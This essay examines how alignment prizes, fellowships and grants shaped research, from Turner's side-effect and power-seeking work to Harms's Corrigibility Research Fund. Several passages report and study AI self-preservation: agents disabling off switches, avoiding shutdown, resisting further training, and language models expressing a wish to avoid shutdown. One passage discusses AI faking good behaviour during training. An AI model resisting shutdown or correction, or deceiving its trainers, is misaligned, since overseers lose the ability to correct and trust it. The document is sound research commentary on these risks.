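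She was already at MIRI, so the prize didn't discover her, and it didn't pay for most of the research that the essay describes. But it did get her to write an account that other people could follow. This was useful because researchers who don't explain why their theorems matter are unlikely to attract collaborators.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act when none of the learner's hypotheses describes the world completely. A learner using it plans for the worst case that its partial knowledge allows. The agenda has therefore lasted, though only a small group has worked on it and Kosoy is still central to it. Appel might have joined her without the essay, so crediting the prize with infra-Bayesianism as well would go too far.

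### Alexander Turner, from side effects to power

Turner first won a prize for work on side effects. If designers tell a robot to carry a box across a room as fast as possible, it may knock over a vase because nobody mentioned the vase. He proposed whitelisting, in which the designers list the kinds of change a robot may cause and penalize it for any others. Abram Demski pointed out that such a robot might become clingy and try to stop others from changing things too. Turner found a way around this after about five hours of thought, then spent eight more hours formalizing and presenting it.

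In the fourth round he won $7,500 for a more general method, attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Breaking the vase makes any goal that needs a vase harder to achieve, so the agent has a reason not to break it. Disabling the off switch makes nearly every other goal easier to achieve, so the method penalizes that too. A designer doesn't need to list everything that matters, but she must still choose which other goals to include and how heavily to penalize changes.

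Turner developed the first of these ideas for his CHAI application, not for the contest, and then extended it for a course project in Bayesian statistics. He thought about it on walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. The first prize therefore mostly rewarded work he already had other reasons to do. The prize may still have led him to write more, but he seems to have gained at least as much from Demski's criticism, which cost the organizers nothing.

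In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which often makes charitable grants to individuals, gave Turner $30,000 towards a thesis on corrigibility and on limiting how hard AI systems optimize. The theorems he is now best known for came after that grant.

In 2021, Turner and several colleagues proved that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to one of three other outcomes, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one it values most. It will avoid shutdown three times out of four, or 99 times out of 100 if there are 99 other outcomes. This result and the earlier method for limiting side effects both depend on measuring how well an agent could achieve many different goals, so the result looks like a natural development of the method.

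Others have used the theorems extensively. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built on them in 2023 to ask what trained agents would do in unfamiliar situations. Thornley, Cullen and colleagues, and Biyani and colleagues all cite them as a reason to think agents might resist shutdown.

The theorems also have serious critics. Krakovna and Kramar's extension assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, since someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most ways of rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Turner himself has warned against treating the theorems as forecasts of what trained systems will do. So the idea has clearly lasted,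 but the theorems are better evidence that power is useful for many goals than that any particular AI system will seek it.

The Long-Term Future Fund can reasonably claim to have paid for some of this work. Turner had already won two prizes and completed an internship in the field, so the fund didn't discover him. The contest may have helped the fund notice him, though there is no public evidence that it did. That would have been useful to alignment even if the prize money itself changed nothing.

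### J. Dmitri Gallow's reply

CAIS's philosophy fellowship also produced a challenge to the view that most goals lead to power-seeking. In "Instrumental Convergence?", Gallow imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. He found that they would tend to preserve their own desires, leave less to chance and keep their options open. But he judged that these tendencies only weakly support the conclusion that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

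Gallow usefully distinguishes a tendency from a likely disaster. An agent may be somewhat more likely to choose the option that leaves it more choices later, and still not try to take over anything. But developers don't choose an AI system's desires at random, so his results don't establish that the systems they build will be safe.

The paper was among the fellows' drafts by October 2023, and in June 2026 Thorstad used it to support his claim that the standard argument for shutdown resistance needs much stronger premises. If an agent has several goals, including that people should flourish, staying switched on may help with some and conflict with others. One critic's use of the paper is weak evidence of influence, but it meets the two-year test and, unlike the experiments on Thornley's proposal, doesn't involve the original author.

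There is a fairly strong case that the fellowship paid for this work, because CAIS employed philosophers specifically to examine arguments like this one. Gallow applied methods from his own subject to a claim that alignment researchers already cared about, without first having to become a machine-learning researcher. Myers's evidence suggests that short moves like this are the cheapest. It is unknown whether he would have written the paper anyway.

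### What five histories can't settle

These five ideas are a poor sample. Four were easy to trace because somebody still discusses them, and ideas cited as having been right are much easier to find than ideas nobody mentions. The AI Alignment Prize and AI Alignment Awards together made more than 25 awards, and the CAIS fellows wrote at least 13 papers. Five examples can't show what share of that work lasted, or whether a prize produces more lasting ideas per dollar than a fellowship.

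Looking only at outsiders also leaves out some of the work the contests rewarded. One winning entry in AI Alignment Awards was a paper by Anthropic researchers on using language models to write test questions. Thornley cites it as evidence that models sometimes express a wish to avoid shutdown. It may well be the contest's most widely used entry, but the researchers already worked in the field, and the contest neither found them nor paid for the experiments.

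Kosoy's account is a counterexample to the view that prizes only reward what people would have written anyway, and Gallow's paper shows that a philosopher can contribute something useful without retraining as an engineer. These histories suggest that funders should pay attention to what happens after an award. Thornley, Kosoy and Turner each had a salary, a fellowship or a grant that let them keep developing their ideas. Thornley's theorems might have been as little used as Snyder's if a prize had been the only support.

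That pattern could also arise because better ideas attract both users and money. To find out, someone would have to follow every winner of one of these contests, including those nobody cites, and record what other support each had and when it began.

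## Why funders moved from one instrument to another

Nobody seems to have tracked what became of the AI Alignment Prize's entrants before its organizers closed it in early 2019. After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success in *Announcement* and said the entries were better and more numerous than they had dared to hope. When they closed it a year later, they said it had stimulated a lot of good work.

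### The end of the AI Alignment Prize

The organizers said that participation had fallen from round to round, so the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. For the final round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev had tried to reverse the decline by allowing more time and promising to try to give feedback on early entries, but the number of entries still fell.

Slepnev explained in the comments that he had suggested cancelling the prize and the others had agreed. His main reason was that he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. He thought that offering ten times as much money would mostly attract bad entries. More prestige would have helped, but the organizers had none to offer, and he expected each fall in entries to lower the prize's prestige and so reduce entries further. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI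 Alignment Prize* also lists the lack of prestige as a problem, along with the time the organizers had to put in.

One reader disputed the idea of a downward spiral, arguing that when fewer people enter, each has a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should level off above zero. The reader added that if a round produced nothing worth rewarding, the organizers could cancel the prize then and lose very little. This is a good argument about the money, but it doesn't help an organizer who has run out of enthusiasm. Slepnev would still have had to publicize each round and read the entries.

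Alexander Turner had described in the comments how he developed his first winning entry in his spare time, and Slepnev said he had got into the subject in a similar way. Slepnev concluded that a prize for the best work probably wasn't the best use of money, and that getting more people started would be better. He wrote that this probably shouldn't be a competition, because beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes one, and suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

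This is close to the case for mentored fellowships, but it was based on a handful of comments. One commenter suggested surveying the entrants, in case one winner's experience wasn't typical. Others warned that nearly everyone with time to mentor was already mentoring. Mowshowitz told readers to pester him if he hadn't written up the lessons of the prize within a month. Several did, and one later looked through his posts and found no write-up. The funders who ran contests in 2022 and 2023 therefore had little more than these comments to learn from.

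Another reader thought that critics of the prize were judging it too soon. If a few researchers do most of the best work, they will win the early rounds, often with work they would have done anyway. The reader admitted that paying for such work wastes money. The benefit comes later, when other capable people notice that the money keeps coming and spend the months needed to compete. That could easily take more than a year, so funders should promise to keep awarding prizes for a long time, which requires a lot of money and trust.

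In 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev said only that they would award further AI Alignment Prizes if the first was successful. They then opened one round at a time, and the longest lasted five and a half months. Somebody whose idea needed a year's work had no reason to expect that a round would be open when they finished.

Two people in the thread had been making plans anyway. One hadn't finished an entry in time and was looking forward to the next round, and the other was a PhD student who expected to have more to write up in a year or two. Both fit the argument, though two is a very small number. Supporters could also use the argument to excuse almost any failed prize by saying that it needed another year. A funder who took the argument seriously would have to decide at the start how many years to allow.

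In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund was also giving grants to individuals, including Turner, so a promising newcomer no longer depended on winning a prize. But Christiano hadn't given up on prizes. The contest he ran at ARC three years later gave feedback on rough ideas and paid everyone who met a standard, which addressed some of Slepnev's complaints. It also helped ARC find people to hire, so the organizers had a better reason to spend time on it.

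The organizers based the closure only on evidence about how many people were entering. They didn't claim that the ideas were getting worse, and in the same announcement they awarded $20,000, the largest sum of any round.

### From contests to a $160 million grant

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began using contests and fellowships in 2022 and 2023, when it paid for AI Alignment Awards, the CAIS philosophy fellowship and its own AI Worldviews Contest. The Worldviews Contest was meant to change the foundation's views. The foundation gave a first prize to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI systems are less than 1% likely, by default, to fake good behaviour during training while pursuing other goals.

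Readers asked the foundation to explain how these essays had affected its views. If the essays had persuaded it, it would presumably have become less worried about AI and in less of a hurry. Instead it later made much larger grants. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million to spend. In July 2026 it awarded up to $160 million to a single research organization, Resolution (formerly Sequent).

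Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives two reasons for acting on this scale now. The first is that AI systems are now good enough to make real progress on theory, so an organization with plenty of computing power can partly automate alignment research. The second is that more money is available for AI safety, and more may follow from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Both reasons reflect a worry about time, because Resolution thinks that superintelligence could arrive within the next few years and that academics and small nonprofits can't keep pace with the companies building it.

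These are the recipient's reasons, and a recipient will naturally think its grant was a good idea. But Coefficient Giving's own priorities seem to fit those reasons. In an introduction to the foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, listed the pace of AI progress, taking ownership of big problems and becoming more agile among his themes. The Resolution grant was quick, taking six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while some applicants to PrincInt's winter fellowship waited eight weeks for an answer.

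The foundation had also changed since 2023. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that its giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, and that it had brought in an almost entirely new leadership team. It also had more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it directed over $100 million in 2024 from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer, and had already more than doubled that amount in 2025.

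Coefficient Giving's work in global health shows how much expected income can affect its spending. In 2026 it raised the amount it set aside for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and attributed it mainly to the money it expected from future donations. A similar expectation could well have made it more willing to spend on alignment, although it hasn't said so about the Resolution grant.

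A foundation can't give away $160 million through small prizes. AI Alignment Awards paid an average of $5,500 per award, so it would take about 29,000 awards of that size. Even the Alignment Project, with its two stages of review, distributed only about a quarter of the $160 million. One large grant to a trusted organization takes far less of the foundation's time per dollar, and that would be true even if the contests had been very successful.

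Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution consists of $108 million up front and another $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on a combination of hiring success and need for computing power. As far as Resolution has described the terms, none of the money depends on solving a particular problem, so this is still a grant in which the funder bears most of the risk.

It also moves the job of finding people from the foundation to Resolution, which will pay well above academic salaries and is recruiting theorists as well as engineers. A mathematician could get a permanent job there, with colleagues and computing, which no prize and few fellowships can offer. But Resolution wants a critical mass of world-class researchers who already agree that alignment is urgent, and it didn't present the grant as a way to attract people from other fields. Marta would be an unlikely hire. Her best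 chance of funding might be the small budget that Resolution can pass on to researchers elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving has added much larger grants without replacing its fellowships. In a newsletter, it still advertises fellowships, scholarships and money for people changing career. The share of its money that reaches newcomers directly may have fallen, even if the amount hasn't.

### OpenAI stops choosing the projects itself

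OpenAI's changes had more to do with staff departures. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team behind the fast grants, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

By OpenAI's timetable, the last grantees should have received their money only about a month earlier. They kept their funding, as far as outsiders can tell, but the team that had chosen their topics was gone. OpenAI doesn't appear to have run a second round or explained why not. The results can't have been the reason, since a student on a one-year fellowship would barely have started.

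OpenAI's next large contribution was $7.5 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project in February 2026. OpenAI said that companies like itself are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other useful kinds of research. It wanted independent teams to test different assumptions and develop ideas that might not fit any one company's plans.

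OpenAI chose the Alignment Project because UK AISI had funders from several sectors, a selection process already under way and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. This meant OpenAI could support outside research without reviewing applications itself. OpenAI also said that its grant wouldn't create a new programme and that Renaissance Philanthropy would help with the administration.

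One explanation is that OpenAI changed its mind about what it wanted from outsiders. In 2023 it saw alignment mainly as a machine-learning problem, but by 2026 it thought progress might depend on more fundamental breakthroughs. The Alignment Project, which backs economists and physicists, fits the later view better. But OpenAI didn't mention its earlier grants or express any disappointment with them.

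The simpler explanation is that OpenAI no longer had a team to run a grants programme and UK AISI did. This fits OpenAI's stated reasons, since it praised UK AISI largely for work that OpenAI would otherwise have had to do. OpenAI still selects some people itself, through the Safety Fellowship that began in September 2026. The fellowship gives it a group of researchers using its own models, which it couldn't get by contributing to a British fund.

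OpenAI had found a fund with a process already running, but it may not have that option again soon. UK AISI now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but it had plenty of applicants (more than 800), and the projects are too new for anyone to have judged them a failure.

Money and staff are the obvious possible reasons for waiting to run a second round. UK AISI raised the £27 million from a coalition of more than a dozen governments, companies and charities, and it would probably have to ask many of them again. The alignment researchers who advise the 60 projects under way may also have no time to help another 60. Either would be a good reason to wait, but applicants can't tell which it was. A physicist who narrowly missed out in the first round doesn't know whether to improve her proposal or give up on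 it.

### One manager, two instruments

The Corrigibility Research Fund is useful for comparison because one person, Max Harms, decides on both its grants and its prizes. It began in 2026 with a conversation between Harms and Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, at LessOnline, a gathering for LessWrong readers. Both were interested in corrigibility and thought it received too little money. McCluskey provided the money, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, agreed to house the fund. Harms manages it without pay and can't award grants or prizes to his colleagues at MIRI.

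In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. He relied so much on prizes mostly for the usual reasons, such as paying for results and getting more research per dollar, but he also wanted to draw public attention to good ideas and spare researchers an application.

These arguments are reasonable, but Harms didn't support any of them with the record of earlier alignment prizes. His design does avoid the problem that ended the AI Alignment Prize. Nobody has to enter, so a lack of entries can't embarrass the organizer, and he can reward work he finds on a forum even if its author has never heard of the fund.

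The first round of grants closed on 23 August. More than 100 people applied, asking for about $2.5 million in total, and Harms gave eight grants worth $132,000. He sorted the applications into obvious rejections, obviously promising ones, mediocre ones, and ones where he couldn't tell whether the applicant was excellent or trying to trick him. He thinks only the last group is worth much of a funder's time. He believes funders should usually reject mediocre projects, because he expects a few outstanding ones to provide most of the benefit.

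Harms often learned more from an applicant's history than from the proposal. He knows this favours people who are already known and makes the field insular. His ideal applicant was a relative outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. He was wary of people who cited his work superficially, since the citations could easily have been prompted by an AI agent. Small requests helped, because a mistake would cost less and he could give more later.

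Claude, the AI model he used as a check, gave a different assessment from his of whether the applicant was promising in about a fifth of cases. After looking again, he usually accepted Claude's assessment, but he overruled it in three cases. He admits that the overall agreement is unimpressive, since labelling every applicant "not promising" would have matched his judgments more often. The exercise mostly made him pay attention and give some people a second chance.

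Two of the eight grantees had contacted Harms before the fund existed. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Harms complained that almost nobody had tested his theory of corrigibility and asked for collaborators to get in touch. Ian Kahn, a graduate student, and Ben Saudek, who is studying mathematics and philosophy at the University of Michigan, both wrote to him after hearing the interview. Kahn later got $35,000, the largest grant, to build a test of how corrigible AI models are and to train models to be more corrigible. Saudek got $3,000 for a similar training project, though Harms mainly hopes the grant will keep Saudek thinking about the theory.

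So more than a quarter of the grant money went to people who had heard a podcast and then spent months discussing the subject with an expert. Harms also invited Jared Glover, the founder of a robotics company, to join his research group while they refined Glover's proposal. Glover got $20,000 to study how models represent corrigibility internally. This is quite close to what Slepnev had recommended seven years earlier, which was to provide money and advice in small steps. Because Kahn and Glover received advice as well as money, nobody can credit the grants alone if either stays in the field.

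The prizes went mostly to different people. Harms gave out $27,000 in July, partly to get practice and build interest in the fund, and $48,000 in September. He plans to award at least $60,000 more in mid-December. In judging the prizes, he looked for work from 2026 or the previous few years that advanced the understanding of corrigibility. He warned readers not to take the exact amounts too seriously.

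He gave $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for *Corrigibility Transformation*, which he considered perhaps the clearest advance. An AI system that has only partly learned its goal often has a reason to resist further training, because the training might change that goal. In Hudson's method, the system predicts what reward it would earn if it could refuse changes without penalty. If it accepts the changes, it gets a reward based on that prediction, so it gains nothing by resisting. In theory, this works for almost any goal and doesn't make the system less capable.

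The paper came out in 2025, although Harms had originally announced the prizes for research done in 2026. Making an exception seems sensible, because he had overlooked the paper when it appeared and a retroactive prize is one of the few instruments that let a funder correct such a mistake.

Harms also deliberately passed over seven well-known people: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who helped to found the subject, and Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Wei Dai and John Wentworth. He said they deserved praise, but the money was modest and would do more for researchers who hadn't yet "made it" and were clearly working on corrigibility now. Christiano had funded the AI Alignment Prize, Armstrong and Dai had won money from it, and Soares and Wentworth had judged AI Alignment Awards.

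Harms's rule addresses the concern of people who lost interest in the AI Alignment Prize because the winners already had salaries and reputations. It directs money to people whose plans the money is more likely to affect, whereas Christiano had wanted to pay for good work no matter who did it. But a prize that excludes the most respected people in a field may carry less prestige, and Slepnev thought the earlier prize lacked prestige.

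Comparing Harms's grantees with his prizewinners in two years wouldn't be a fair test of whether the grants or the prizes did better. The average grant was $16,500, while the prizewinners received around $3,000 each. The prizewinners had also finished something good before Harms paid them, so more of them will probably still be in the field in 2028 even if the prizes have no effect. Hudson would count in both groups, since he won a prize and also got a $20,000 grant for his new research group.

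Harms sees grants and prizes as complementary. He hopes a grant will get a project started and prizes will support it once it has proved itself, and he allows the same work to win more than once, even in different years. For somebody like Marta, this could be better than either instrument alone, because she would have money while she worked and a prize for a good result would pay for some of the next project.

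She would have to believe that the prizes will still exist by then. Harms wants them to become regular, predictable and large, as the AI Alignment Prize's defender had asked, so that researchers aim for them year after year. But he has told researchers that the fund isn't guaranteed to last. McCluskey has suggested that more money will come if there are good opportunities, and Harms has already given out more than he promised. It's encouraging that the donor is pleased so far, but no one could plan two years of work around that.

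Some funders now try to solve the same problem by attaching grants to open prizes. Cambridge Digital Minds offers follow-on funding as well as cash in its Inter-AI Morality Prize, and invites finalists to a workshop. This gives newcomers who do well a way to continue, whether or not the prize runs again.

### Deciding before the results are in

None of these funders waited long enough to find out whether the researchers its programme brought in would stay in the field. The AI Alignment Prize closed a year after its first winners were announced. OpenAI's team was disbanded within weeks of the last payments, and UK AISI cast doubt on a second round while its first projects were still starting. By contrast, fellowships such as MATS have kept the same basic design for several years, which is one reason career figures exist for them.

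Funders can have good reasons not to wait for results. If Resolution is right that superintelligence may be only a few years away, a foundation would be foolish to spend two of those years tracking contest winners. A prize that takes several years to change anybody's plans would then be a poor choice even if it worked perfectly. Urgency also favours people who can contribute immediately over, say, a philosopher who needs a year to learn the field. But this argument depends on how little time is left. It doesn't show that contests and fellowships failed, and it gives people who expect AI to develop more slowly no reason to think they did.

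Coefficient Giving could sometimes have gathered evidence without sacrificing speed. It had funded both AI Alignment Awards and the CAIS fellowship, and by the summer of 2026 nearly three years had passed since the awards named their winners and the fellowship ended. The foundation could have found out in an afternoon what the two dozen or so winners and fellows were doing now. It may have done so, but it doesn't appear to have published the answer.
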